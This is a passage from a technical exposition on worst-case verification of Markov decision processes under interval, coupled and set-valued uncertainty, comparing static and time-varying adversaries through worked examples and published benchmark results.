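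Finite abstractions need the time-varying interpretation even when the physical system's dynamics never change. The system can enter a region at one point on its first visit and at another on its next, so the probability of leaving can differ between visits. The worst case over static choices could then be lower than the true probability of failure, so it would not be a safety guarantee.

A time-varying adversary can always repeat the same choice, so its worst case is at least as bad as a static adversary's. The time-varying value is therefore a valid but conservative bound for a system with fixed probabilities, according to course slides on the website of the model checker PRISM. The slides also describe the time-varying assumption as often unrealistic, depending on the time scales involved.

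### The adversary's own decision process

If the controller follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, only the adversary has choices left. It then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the allowed distributions and its goal is failure. For intervals, the adversary needs only the corners of each credal set, so it has finitely many actions.

A finite MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state, both for discounted returns and for reachability over an unlimited horizon. Without a deadline, the remaining problem is the same on every visit to a state, so a choice that is best on one visit is best on every visit. For the adversary, such a policy assigns one fixed distribution to each state. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, these distributions form a single model in the set, which a static adversary could have chosen at the start.

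Grand-Clément gives this argument for discounted returns. Chen and colleagues use it to prove that the two readings give the same lowest and highest reachability probabilities in interval Markov chains, which are interval MDPs with one action per state. Bart and colleagues prove the same result and extend it to intervals whose endpoints contain parameters.

*Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) allows any closed convex set of distributions in each state, not only sets defined by intervals, with independent choices in different states. It shows that fixed Markov chains, processes whose probabilities may depend on the full history, and a formulation based on betting all give the same bounds on the probability of ever reaching a set of states and on the expected time to reach it.

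For the lowest probability, the main step of their proof is short. Let v(s) be the lowest probability of reaching the target from state s that a time-varying adversary can achieve. Outside the target,

v(s) = min over p in Γ(s) of Σₜ p(t) · v(t).

Choosing a minimising distribution in every state gives a fixed Markov chain, and v solves that chain's reachability equation. The chain's reachability probability from s is the smallest solution of that equation, so it is at most v(s). No adversary can achieve a probability below v(s), so the chain's probability equals v(s).

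An adversary that picks a best option in each state and keeps to it may still fall short of the highest probability of failure. Suppose that it can either wait in a state or move to failure. Both options have the value 1 in the equation, because an adversary that waits now can still move later, but a fixed chain that always waits never fails. With finitely many corners, the adversary can avoid this problem by choosing, among equally good options, one that brings failure closer.

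The adversary may have no best choice when the set has infinitely many corners. In an example from Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, the adversary may pick any whole number n from 2 upwards. The system then moves to the target with probability 1/n, moves to a dead end with probability 1/n² and otherwise stays put. If n stays fixed, the system eventually reaches the target with probability n/(n+1), which is 0.91 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. No allowed chain reaches the target with probability 1, but a static adversary can get arbitrarily close, so the upper bound is 1 under both readings.

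The agreement also holds when the controller chooses its actions. According to the PRISM slides, for unlimited reachability in interval MDPs, both players need only policies that depend on the current state, and the order in which they choose doesn't affect the value. A controller facing a fixed model could learn its probabilities during the run, which can help in many models of the set. But learning can't raise the guarantee, because the set contains a fixed model in which even a controller that knew all the probabilities from the start could do no better than the worst-case value.

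All these results concern one probability at a time. PCTL, a logic for claims about probabilities, lets a verifier combine several. Suppose a step leads to the goal with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. No fixed chain satisfies the claim that this probability is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.4. Under the interval MDP semantics of Chen and colleagues, the claim holds because each half may use its own choice of distribution. They also show that checking PCTL takes polynomial time under the time-varying reading, but that under the static reading it is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem not known to be in NP when they wrote.

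### The exception for open intervals

The argument about the adversary's own MDP holds only if the adversary has a best choice, which may not exist when an interval is open. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) gives an example with a single uncertain step. At each attempt, the system reaches its target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it tries again. If the adversary must keep the same probability for every attempt, the worst-case probability of eventually reaching the target is 1, however small the probability it picks.

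A time-varying adversary can lower the probability of success at each attempt. In Sproston's example it uses 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and the system reaches the target with a total probability of only about 0.71. If the adversary instead starts at 0.005 and halves the probability each time, the probabilities of all the attempts add up to 0.01, so the system succeeds with a probability of at most 1%. By starting lower still, the adversary can push the probability of success arbitrarily close to 0.

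This strategy needs unlimited memory. The journal version, *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains*, notes that an adversary with finite memory can't prevent eventual success. It also shows that, among questions about probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, the readings give different answers only on whether every allowed choice reaches the target with probability 1. They give the same answer on whether some choice does, and on whether some or all choices reach it with probability 0.

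Closing the interval removes the disagreement, because a static adversary can then choose 0 and prevent success as well. A known positive lower limit also removes it. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least one in a billion, neither adversary can prevent eventual success. An engineer who knows only that success is possible at every attempt has no such limit, so can't rule out a system whose chances shrink so quickly that it may never succeed.

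### Deadlines

With a bounded horizon, the readings can give different bounds even when every interval is closed. In an invented example, a system stays in its starting state with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise leaves by whichever of two routes the adversary chooses. The slow route always ends in failure, exactly three steps later. The fast route takes one further step, which leads to failure with probability 0.5 and to permanent safety otherwise.

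Suppose the deadline is five steps. If a static adversary always uses the slow route, failure occurs when the system leaves within the first two steps, which has probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If the adversary always uses the fast route, the probability of failure is only 0.469. Any fixed mixture gives a probability between these two, so the static worst case is 0.75.

A time-varying adversary uses the slow route for the first two steps and then switches to the fast one. It gets the same 0.75 and adds 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.0625) from runs that leave on the third or fourth step, for a total of 0.844.

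| Deadline (steps) | Time-varying worst case | Static worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.922 | 0.875 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.003 |

The two readings give different bounds because the adversary's best choice depends on how many steps remain. If we add the number of remaining steps to the state, the starting state with four steps left and the starting state with two steps left become different states. In this larger model, the time-varying adversary makes one fixed choice per state, while the static adversary of the original model must make the same choice in every copy of an original state.

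Both worst cases in the table tend to 1 as the deadline moves later, so the difference between them tends to 0. The difference also vanishes for every other interval model under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. Some fixed model M attains the worst-case failure probability over an unlimited horizon, and no adversary can exceed that value by any deadline. A static adversary that chooses M falls short of it only by the probability that M fails after the deadline. The two worst cases therefore differ by at most this probability, which tends to 0 as the deadline moves later.

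How fast the difference between the two worst cases shrinks depends on how long runs last. If runs last at most T steps on average from every starting state, at most half of them last longer than 2T steps, and at most one in 1,024 lasts longer than 20T. The two worst cases then differ by less than 0.001 for a horizon of 20T. Sangalli and colleagues prove that the largest expected time to reach a set of states is finite exactly when the lowest probability of reaching that set is 1, so such a T exists if every allowed model is certain to end its run eventually.

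The time-varying and static worst cases can differ substantially even over a horizon of thousands of steps. Suppose the system leaves its starting state with probability 0.001 at each step and the slow route takes 2,000 steps. With a deadline of 2,600 steps, the time-varying worst case is 0.69 and the static one is 0.46. Runs on the slow route last 3,000 steps on average, so the deadline falls before a typical run ends.

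Discounted returns show a similar pattern. In *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021), Zhu, Xiang and colleagues plan when to restore worn components and test their method on simulated turbofan engine data. They cite a 2005 result by Nilim and El Ghaoui that the difference between the readings tends to 0 as the horizon grows, and they adopt the static reading.

Whether the adversary is static or time-varying can also change which policy looks best. In an example from the PRISM slides, the controller must reach a goal at exactly the second step. Taking action a twice succeeds only if the action has one outcome the first time and the other the second time. The probability p of the outcome needed first lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A time-varying adversary uses p = 0.4 and then p = 0.6, so the probability of success is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. A static adversary must keep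 the same p, and the lowest value of p(1 − p) is 0.24. Taking action b twice succeeds with probability 0.2. The controller should therefore choose action b against a time-varying adversary and action a against a static one.

Even without a deadline, a task with several stages can have a different value when the adversary chooses again at every step than when the probabilities are fixed. If a robot must visit one zone before another, the verifier adds the robot's progress to the state. The adversary may then choose different probabilities at the same physical location before and after the robot visits the first zone. According to the slides, the computed value is again a conservative bound for a fixed model.

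The static worst case is hard to compute directly because the probability of meeting a deadline is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities, and its degree can grow with the horizon. Trying many fixed models and taking the highest failure probability gives only a lower bound on the static worst case. Without a proof that no other model is worse, the time-varying bound remains the safe one to report.

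### Coupled sets and what the adversary sees

For coupled sets, letting the adversary choose again can matter over every horizon. Suppose the earlier car, whose mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, is more likely to fail on a climb if it is heavy and on a bend if it is light. A static adversary must choose one mass for the whole journey, but a time-varying adversary that sees where the car is can choose 1,050 kilograms on the climb and 950 on the bend. The model it uses at each step still has a single mass for all states, as the coupling requires. But only the probabilities for the car's current state affect that step, so the coupling never restricts the adversary.

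Grand-Clément proves the general result that a time-varying adversary that sees the current state and action has exactly the same strategies whether it chooses from a coupled set or from its rectangular hull. The hull is the smallest rectangular set that contains the coupled set. The theorems built on this fact concern discounted returns, but the strategies are the same whatever the objective, so the conclusion also holds for reachability, with or without a deadline.

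Over an unlimited horizon, the rectangular bound can therefore be too pessimistic for a coupled set only if the adversary cannot choose freely in response to the state. A verifier who wants to use the fact that the car has a single mass to get a better bound must also show that the mass stays fixed during the run, or at least rarely changes.

Grand-Clément distinguishes three versions of the time-varying adversary by what it sees before it chooses:

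| What the adversary sees | What it can gain from a coupled set |
|---|---|
| The current state and action | The whole rectangular hull |
| The current state only | Independence between states, while the actions within one state stay coupled |
| Neither, only earlier states and actions | Anything from nothing to the whole hull |

Whether the adversary sees the action matters when the controller randomises. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the adversary decides which of two actions leads to a good state and which to a bad one. An adversary that sees the action can always send the system to the bad state. If it sees only the state, the controller can choose each action with equal probability and reach the good state half the time. Against a static adversary, the controller can try one action, observe the result and choose correctly from then on, because the two actions are coupled and the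 outcome of one reveals the outcome of the other.

An adversary that must choose before seeing the current state can still gain by alternating between models. Grand-Clément's example has two states, here called left and right, and a single action. The system earns 1 when it stays and 0 when it switches. One model sends the system left from both states, another sends it right from both, and the uncertainty set also contains every mixture of the two. The system starts on the left. The adversary sends it right, then left, and so on, so it switches at every step and earns nothing. Each move is certain, so the adversary knows the current state without seeing it.

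A static adversary can't make the system switch states at every step, because any fixed mixture sends it to the left with the same probability from both states, so it sometimes stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, even the worst fixed mixture leaves a return of about 5 out of a possible 10. The rectangular hull also contains a fixed model that always switches states. An adversary that alternates produces the same behavior, and therefore achieves the worst case of the whole hull.

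We can turn the example into a safety problem by giving each switch a 1% chance of a crash. Within 100 steps, the alternating adversary causes a crash with probability 0.63, while the worst fixed mixture causes one with probability about 0.39.

When moves are random, an adversary that can't see the current state has to guess it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two locations. On a wet floor, the robot falls with probability 0.4 at the first location and 0.1 at the second, and on a dry floor these probabilities are reversed. An adversary that sees where the robot has landed can make it fall with probability 0.4. If the adversary must choose the floor before the toss, the probability of a fall is only 0.25, the same as with a static adversary.

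Grand-Clément compares this adversary's task to a partially observable MDP, in which a decision-maker acts on probabilities for the current state instead of seeing it. The controller may then also need to change its behaviour over time. In a four-state example, the best policy with a fixed rule guarantees a return of 0.3, while one that changes its rule after the first step guarantees 0.3125.

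## How much does independence between states add to the widening?

A system with one or two unknown quantities can have a narrow range of possible failure probabilities and still get wide interval bounds. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It uses a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas in unknown parameters. The only path to the target has three uncertain steps, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The system therefore reaches the target with probability p(1 − p)q, which has a maximum of 17.5% at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7.

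An interval model keeps the range of each step's probability but loses the link between steps. The adversary can then choose 0.6 for one step and 0.7 for another, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%. This requires p = 0.6 in one state and p = 0.3 in the next, but p must have the same value in both. Heck and colleagues call such a worst case spurious. The probability stays below 20% for every allowed p and q, but the interval model is too loose to prove this.

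The lower end moves too:

| Model | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One p shared by both states | 12.6% | 17.5% | 4.9 points |
| Interval model | 7.2% | 29.4% | 22.2 points |

Of the 22.2 percentage points, 4.9 come from not knowing p and q, and any valid bound must include them. The other 17.3 appear only because the interval model lets p differ between states.

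### A hundred laps in an unknown wind

Three steps are too few for the effect to grow much. Suppose a vehicle flies laps of ten legs beside a wall, in a wind that stays the same for the whole flight. On odd-numbered legs, the wind pushes the vehicle towards the wall with probability p. On even-numbered legs, the vehicle flies the other way and this probability is 1 − p. The operator knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The vehicle hits the wall if the wind pushes it towards the wall on all ten legs of a lap. Otherwise, it starts the next lap at its normal distance.

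This invented model has 20 states. One is the wall, and ten represent the start of a leg when every earlier leg of the lap has brought a push. The other nine represent the start of legs 2 to 10 when at least one earlier leg has not brought a push, which makes the rest of the lap safe. Only the ten states with an unbroken run of pushes have uncertain rows that matter. In each of them, the probability of a push lies between 0.3 and 0.7, whether it equals p or 1 − p.

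In a fixed wind, the vehicle hits the wall in a given lap with probability p⁵(1 − p)⁵, which is at most 1/1,024, at p = 0.5. Over 100 laps, or 1,000 steps, the true worst case is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^100, or 9.3%. The interval model allows a push with probability 0.7 on every leg, so its worst-case probability of hitting the wall is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, per lap and 94.3% over 100 laps.

| Laps | Range with one fixed wind | Interval bounds |
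|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% to 0.10% | 0.0006% to 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.4% to 1.0% | 0.006% to 24.9% |
| 100 | 4.0% to 9.3% | 0.06% to 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% to 62.4% | 0.6% to 100% |
| 10,000 | 98.3% to 100% | 5.7% to 100% |

After 10,000 laps the vehicle has almost certainly hit the wall in any wind, so the true range has shrunk to less than two points. The interval bounds still span 94 points, because the model also allows the vehicle to be pushed with probability only 0.3 on every leg.

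As with the one-state machine, the peak width depends mainly on the ratio between the highest and lowest failure rates. That ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, on a single leg. In the interval model, it compounds over the ten legs, so the highest failure rate per lap is about 4,800 times the lowest. With one fixed wind, the ratio per lap is only 2.4, because a higher risk on odd legs comes with a lower risk on even legs. The greatest width over any number of laps is about 31 points with a fixed wind, compared with almost 100 in the interval model.

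The overstatement nearly doubles with each pair of legs added to the lap, because each pair multiplies the true worst case per lap by 0.25 and the interval model's by 0.49. The overstatement is a factor of 29 for ten legs and would be more than 800 for twenty.

Both the 94.3% and the gap require an adversary that can choose a separate probability for each state, but the probabilities don't have to change over time. A static adversary can set the probability of a push to 0.7 in each of the ten states before the first lap and leave it there.

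An adversary that must apply the same wind to all states can reach the same figure if it can change the wind at every step. It sets p = 0.7 for odd legs and p = 0.3 for even ones. It doesn't have to see the vehicle, because the number of steps flown determines the leg.

| What the adversary may choose | Worst case over 100 laps |
|---|---|
| One wind, fixed for the whole flight | 9.3% |
| One wind, free to change between laps only | 9.3% |
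| One wind, free to change at every step | 94.3% |
| A separate value for each state, fixed for the whole flight | 94.3% |

An operator who wants to claim 9.3% therefore has to justify assuming that one wind acts on all the legs and that it holds steady for a whole lap. The claim still holds if the wind changes between laps, because p = 0.5 is the worst value for each lap separately.

### When one value is worst everywhere

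If the vehicle instead flies all ten legs in the same direction, the wind pushes it towards the wall with probability p on every leg. The intervals and the 94.3% bound are the same as before, but this time a wind with p = 0.7 attains the bound. The two vehicles have identical interval models, yet the true worst case is 9.3% for one and 94.3% for the other, so we can't tell from the intervals alone how much of the width comes from treating the states as independent.

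Coupling does not tighten the bound if one parameter value is worst in every state at every step of the recursion. A system that uses this value throughout attains each local maximum, and therefore the rectangular bound. The machine with a single working state and an unknown failure probability meets this condition trivially.

The interval bound can be loose even when the overall probability rises with the parameter. Suppose that p lies between 0.3 and 0.5 in the chain of Heck and colleagues. The probability p(1 − p)q now rises with p over the entire range, and its maximum is still 17.5%. The interval model gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5%, because it uses p = 0.5 for the step with probability p and p = 0.3 for the step with probability 1 − p. A verifier who wants to use monotonicity has to check the direction in each state, not just in the overall probability.

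### Shared factors that still give the full hull

Some coupled sets tie every state together and still have the same worst case as their rectangular hull. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) introduce an important family of these in *Robust Markov Decision Process*. They wanted a model less pessimistic than full independence but still easy to solve. One of their examples is a patient whose health changes all depend on shared influences such as genetics and demographics.

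In their model, each row is a mixture of r distributions over the next state, called factors:

P(t | s,a) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) · wᵢ(t).

The weights uₛₐ(i) are known and nonnegative, and they sum to 1 for each state and action. The factors wᵢ are uncertain and shared by all rows. An uncertainty set of this form is called r-rectangular if the adversary can choose each factor independently from its own set.

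Suppose storms drive a ship to either the north or the south shore, with unknown probabilities that are the same wherever the ship is. Storms are more frequent in some places than in others, and those frequencies are known. If the north shore is more dangerous, the adversary's best choice in every place is to make the probability of being driven north as high as possible. Requiring that probability to be the same everywhere therefore doesn't reduce the worst-case risk.

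The algebra is equally short. For any values V(t) of the next states,

Σₜ P(t | s,a) · V(t) = Σᵢ uₛₐ(i) · [Σₜ wᵢ(t) · V(t)].

The bracket doesn't depend on s or a. Since the weights can't be negative, the adversary does best by making each bracket as large as possible, and the same factors do this for every row. One member of the coupled set therefore attains the worst case in all rows at once. Grand-Clément concludes that for every policy that depends only on the current state, the coupled set and its hull have the same worst-case return. The best robust policies are the same too. The conclusion also holds if the weights are uncertain, as long as the adversary can choose them independently for each state and action.

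These results assume discounted returns and rewards that don't depend on the next state. Reachability has no discount, so a verifier can't apply them directly to a safety claim. But another of Grand-Clément's constructions, which adds one state for each factor, shows what carries over. From s, the system moves to the state of factor i with the known probability uₛₐ(i), then moves on according to wᵢ. Only the added states have uncertain rows, and those rows are independent, so the enlarged model is rectangular. Two rounds of recursion on the enlarged model give the same values as one round on the hull of the original model.

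If the factor sets are closed and convex, the result of Krak and colleagues on static and time-varying adversaries applies to the enlarged model over an unlimited horizon. Some fixed choice of factors therefore attains the hull's reachability bound or comes arbitrarily close to it. With a deadline, the hull's bound is exact if the factors may change at every step. Fixed factors may fall short of it, because the more dangerous shore can depend on how much time is left. That shortfall comes from fixing the factors over time, not from sharing them between states.

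The condition on rewards resolves an apparent contradiction with the earlier example of a system that moves between left and right. Both states in that example share a single distribution over the next state, so it is a factor model with one factor, yet the hull's worst case was worse than that of any fixed mixture. This happened because the reward depended on whether the system stayed or switched. In each state, the worst distribution is the one most likely to move the system to the other state, so no single distribution is worst in both. Grand-Clément shows that with rewards of this kind, just evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general, even with one factor.

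In a reachability problem every row uses the same values V(t), so this conflict can't arise as long as the rows are mixtures of the same factors. They aren't if the risk comes from the move itself. When each switch carried a 1% risk of a crash, moving right was risky from the left state but safe from the right one, so the two rows no longer had a common factor.

The laps don't fit the factor form either, because a factor is a distribution over destinations rather than directions of movement. A push on leg 1 takes the vehicle to the start of leg 2, and a push on leg 2 takes it to the start of leg 3, so no single factor can describe both legs. Wind, mass and friction usually affect movement in this way, and the coupling may be worth keeping for such quantities.

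### What the reported gains compare

Goyal and Grand-Clement report that factor sets are less conservative than sets with independent states. This is consistent with a factor set having the same worst case as its own hull, because they compared the factor set with a set other than the hull, which they built separately from the same estimated probabilities.

They tested a machine with ten states, which wears out and needs repair, and a patient with six health states. In both models they scaled the return so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 under the estimated probabilities. The figures below are worst-case returns when a single probability may deviate by up to 0.09, so higher is better:

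| Model and policy | Factor set | Set with independent states |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary optimal policy | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| Machine, best policy for each set | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| Patient, ordinary optimal policy | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Patient, best policy for each set | 36.6 | 38.7 |

Goyal and Grand-Clement note that the factor set is not a subset of the other set. In the factor set, each factor has its own budget for total deviation, so no row can move further than that budget allows. In the other set, all the actions in a state share one larger budget. If a policy uses only one action per state, the adversary can apply the whole budget to that action. This gives it √2 times as much total deviation as in the factor set for the machine model, which has two actions, and √3 times as much for the patient model, which has three.

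The 90.0 and the 85.5 therefore don't measure the effect of independence between states. The rewards in both models depend only on the state and action, so replacing the factor set by its own hull would leave the 90.0 unchanged. In the patient model, the ranking reverses when each set gets its own best policy, with 38.7 for the set with independent states and 36.6 for the factor set. In the machine model, planning for the factor set's uncertainty always gave the ordinary optimal policy.

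A comparison by Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, comes closer to measuring how much independence adds. They drew 200 sets of parameters for each of several models. They built the interval model from the lowest and highest value of each transition probability across the samples. They also searched for a single policy that does well in the worst of the 200 sampled systems, which keeps each sample's probabilities together. In one model, a drone has to avoid obstacles in an uncertain wind. They note that the wind may push the drone left or right into an obstacle but is unlikely to do both.

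| Wind in the drone model | Worst-case success, interval model | Worst-case success, sampled systems |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| Second setting | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Third setting | 5.0% | 44.4% |

These differences partly reflect a better policy, because each method chose its own. They also arise because the higher figures hold for fewer winds. When Rickard and colleagues drew new winds, success fell below the interval model's figure in at most 1.5% of cases, but below the higher figures in about 7% to 10%. A figure such as 44.4% is the worst case over 200 particular winds, not over all possible ones. The search took between 16 and 26 hours, compared with about four minutes for the interval model.

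Outside the drone model, the search gained much less. Both methods finished on seven other benchmark instances, and on six of them their figures differed by at most 0.002. Coupling may still help on these models, since the search may have missed better policies. On one instance it did slightly worse than the interval model, which a perfect search could not do. Still, independence may not be the main cause of a wide bound on a new model.

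### Splitting the width for a given model

A verifier can estimate the split for a particular model and a fixed policy. If the policy could vary, the comparison would mix the looseness of the bound with differences in quality between the two controllers.

The first step is to extract the adversary's worst chain. Robust value iteration selects a distribution at each inner maximum, so the program only has to store these selections. The verifier then checks whether one real system could produce all of these distributions. For the laps, the selected rows require p = 0.7 on odd legs and p = 0.3 on even legs, so the chain is spurious for a steady wind. If a single parameter value fits every row, the bound is exact and no coupled set containing that value can tighten it.

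A misfit is weaker evidence than a fit because the adversary often has several equally good choices, particularly in states where the outcome is already settled, and the program stores only one. Rows in states that the system never reaches also can't affect the result. Before calling the chain spurious, the verifier should therefore look for a single parameter value whose rows are among the adversary's best choices in every state that can affect the result.

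The application determines what counts as one real system. If gusts can reverse between legs, the worst chain for the laps is physically possible and 94.3% is a fair bound. Similarly, a chain in a finite abstraction is not spurious just because its rows differ between visits.

The second step is to search for bad systems that could exist. The verifier picks parameter values, computes the failure probability of each resulting model and keeps the highest and the lowest. Testing only the ends of the parameter range can miss the worst case. In the wind example, raising p from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1 gives failure probabilities of 4.0%, 7.7%, 9.3%, 7.7% and 4.0%. The true worst case is in the middle, and the values at the ends are less than half as high.

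Let the interval bounds be L and U, and let l and u be the lowest and highest probabilities found by the search. Both l and u belong to models in the coupled set, so

real width ≥ u − l, and

width added by the rectangular bound ≤ (U − L) − (u − l).

For 100 laps, the interval bounds are 94.2 points apart, while the lowest and highest search results are 5.3 points apart. So at least 5.3 points of the gap between the bounds reflect real uncertainty, and at most 88.9 come from the rectangular bound. Both figures are exact in this case because the search found the true extremes.

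With a deadline, some of the added width can come from an adversary that changes its choices over time. In the wind example, the stored rows show that the adversary selects the same row on every visit to a state, so independence between states accounts for all 88.9 points of added width.

If u is close to U, a better algorithm can tighten the upper bound only slightly, and the verifier needs better data or a different design. If u is far below U, either the coupling matters or the search has missed a worse case, and the search results alone aren't enough to determine which. Either way, u is only a lower estimate of the worst case, not a safety guarantee.

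To certify a lower figure, the verifier needs a proof that covers every allowed parameter value. For the laps, this proof is short. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the probability of hitting the wall in a given lap is at most 1/1,024 under any steady wind, so the 9.3% over 100 laps is a guaranteed upper bound. Parameter lifting, the method that Heck and colleagues extend, automates such proofs for models too large to treat by hand.

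## Can a tighter uncertainty set for each state rescue the bound?

Some of the looseness of an interval bound arises within a single state's row of transition probabilities, because separate limits on each successor allow combinations of probabilities that the system can't produce. A verifier can exclude many of these combinations while still treating the states as independent, so value iteration works as before. For systems with several dimensions, this can make a nearly vacuous bound useful.

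### Rows that cannot occur

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, illustrate the problem with a point that moves on a plane and gets a random push at each step. The verifier divides the plane into six regions and the range of pushes into five noise cells, each with probability 1/5. For each noise cell, it computes a reachable set, which contains every place the point could land from anywhere in its current region after any push in that cell. From region 1, the first reachable set overlaps regions 1 and 2, the second overlaps regions 2 and 3, and so on up to the fifth, which overlaps regions 5 and 6.

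A region's lower limit is the total probability of the noise cells whose reachable sets lie entirely inside it. Its upper limit is the total for those whose reachable sets touch it. No reachable set fits inside a single region, so every lower limit is 0. The upper limits are 1/5 for regions 1 and 6, and 2/5 for the other four.

These limits allow the distribution (1/5, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 0). The real system can't produce it, because a push from the fifth noise cell always sends the point to region 5 or 6, so those two regions must together receive a probability of at least 1/5. If regions 1 to 3 are the dangerous ones, the adversary will choose this distribution, and can choose it again on every visit to region 1.

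### Limits on groups of regions

One remedy is to add limits for clusters, which are groups of possible successors. For a cluster A, the probabilities must satisfy

L(A) ≤ Σ p(t) over all t in A ≤ U(A),

where L(A) is the total probability of the noise cells whose reachable sets lie inside A, and U(A) is the total for those whose reachable sets touch A. Gracia and Lahijanian call the result a multi-interval MDP. An ordinary interval MDP is the special case in which each cluster contains a single region.

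Earlier models used clusters that don't overlap, such as {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. The limit on {5,6} excludes the distribution above but not (0, 2/5, 2/5, 0, 0, 1/5), which is also impossible because a push from the fourth noise cell must land in region 4 or 5. Using a cluster for every pair of neighbours, including {2,3} and {4,5}, excludes both.

Even these overlapping pairs allow the distribution (1/5, 1/5, 2/5, 0, 1/5, 0), which gives regions 1 to 3 a total probability of 4/5, although only the first three noise cells can reach them. A limit on the total for {1,2,3} would rule this out, but the number of possible clusters roughly doubles with every added region, and six regions have 62. The ordering algorithm for intervals also no longer applies, so the verifier has to solve a linear program for every state and action in every round. According to Gracia and Lahijanian, the computation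 for each program grows with the cube of the number of successors.

### A fixed probability for each noise cell

The verifier knows more than these limits express, since each noise cell has an exact probability. A set-valued MDP uses it directly. With probability P(c), the push comes from noise cell c and the system moves to some region in the cluster q(c), which contains every region that the reachable set touches. The adversary only decides how to divide P(c) among the regions of that cluster. Its worst choice for a failure probability V is

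max over p of Σₜ p(t) · V(t) = Σ over c of P(c) · [max over t in q(c) of V(t)].

For a probability of success, a minimum replaces each maximum. The formula needs no linear program because the adversary's choice in one cluster doesn't limit its choice in another. Within a cluster, no average of the values can exceed the largest one, so the adversary does best by putting all of P(c) on the most dangerous region. The algorithm only has to find that region in each cluster. Gracia and Lahijanian note that it comes from a 2007 planning paper by Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros.

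Suppose that the probabilities of failure from regions 1 to 6 are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.4. The highest values in the five clusters are then 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the worst case is a fifth of their sum, or 0.56. Solving the same small problem for the other uncertainty sets gives:

| Uncertainty set | Lowest failure probability | Highest failure probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
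| Intervals and three separate pairs | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Intervals and all neighbouring pairs | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Set-valued | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued uncertainty set contains the system's true distribution from every point in the region, and that it lies inside the multi-interval set for any choice of clusters. For any cluster A, a noise cell whose reachable set lies inside A must give all its probability to A, and one whose reachable set doesn't touch A gives it none. Every distribution in the set-valued set therefore gives A a probability between L(A) and U(A). Since the adversary has fewer choices in every row, induction over the rounds of value iteration shows that the guaranteed probability of success can't be lower than with the multi-interval set.

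Their theorem also states that the tighter model's upper bound on success can't be higher than the looser model's. This holds if both models are used to evaluate the same policy, but it can fail if a policy is chosen separately for each. Suppose that the looser model puts the success probability of action a at exactly 0.5 and that of action b between 0.4 and 0.9, while the tighter model narrows b's range to between 0.6 and 0.8. If we choose the action with the highest lower bound, we get a with [0.5, 0.5] under the looser model and b with [0.6, 0.8] under the tighter one. The tighter model gives a better guarantee but a wider interval.

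### The three-dimensional unicycle

The largest of Gracia and Lahijanian's control problems is a simulated unicycle with two position coordinates and a heading. Friction and the turning rate are both noisy. The controller must reach a target and avoid unsafe areas, with no deadline. Every model has 27,001 states and ten actions, and only the number of noise cells varies. The bounds below are averages over 100 randomly chosen starting regions, and the times include building the model:

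| Noise cells | Interval bounds on success | Set-valued bounds on success | Time, interval | Time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.048 to 0.976 | 0.411 to 0.969 | 7 min | 12 min |
| 65 | 0.243 to 0.975 | 0.605 to 0.968 | 9 min | 17 min |
| 101 | 0.479 to 0.972 | 0.707 to 0.963 | 13 min | 28 min |

With 37 noise cells, the interval model guaranteed a success rate of only 4.8%, although its controller succeeded in 86.6% of simulated runs. The set-valued model guaranteed 41.1%, and its controller succeeded in 91.3% of simulated runs. Removing impossible rows therefore recovered much of the lost guarantee without any new information about the system.

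Dividing the noise more finely can also achieve much of this improvement. The interval model with 101 noise cells guaranteed 0.479, more than the set-valued model with 37, and took about a minute longer. The set-valued model with 65 cells took 17 minutes and guaranteed 0.605, so it still gave a better bound for the computing time, but its advantage is smaller than the rows of the table suggest.

The multi-interval model was impractical here. With 37 noise cells it took six hours and guaranteed 0.218, and with more cells the controller computation exceeded its six-hour limit. The set-valued model's main drawback is its memory use. It needs a list of regions for every noise cell, so its memory use nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.96 gigabytes, as the number of noise cells increased from 37 to 101. The interval model's memory use fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.55 gigabytes, because smaller noise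 cells have smaller reachable sets and leave fewer possible successors.

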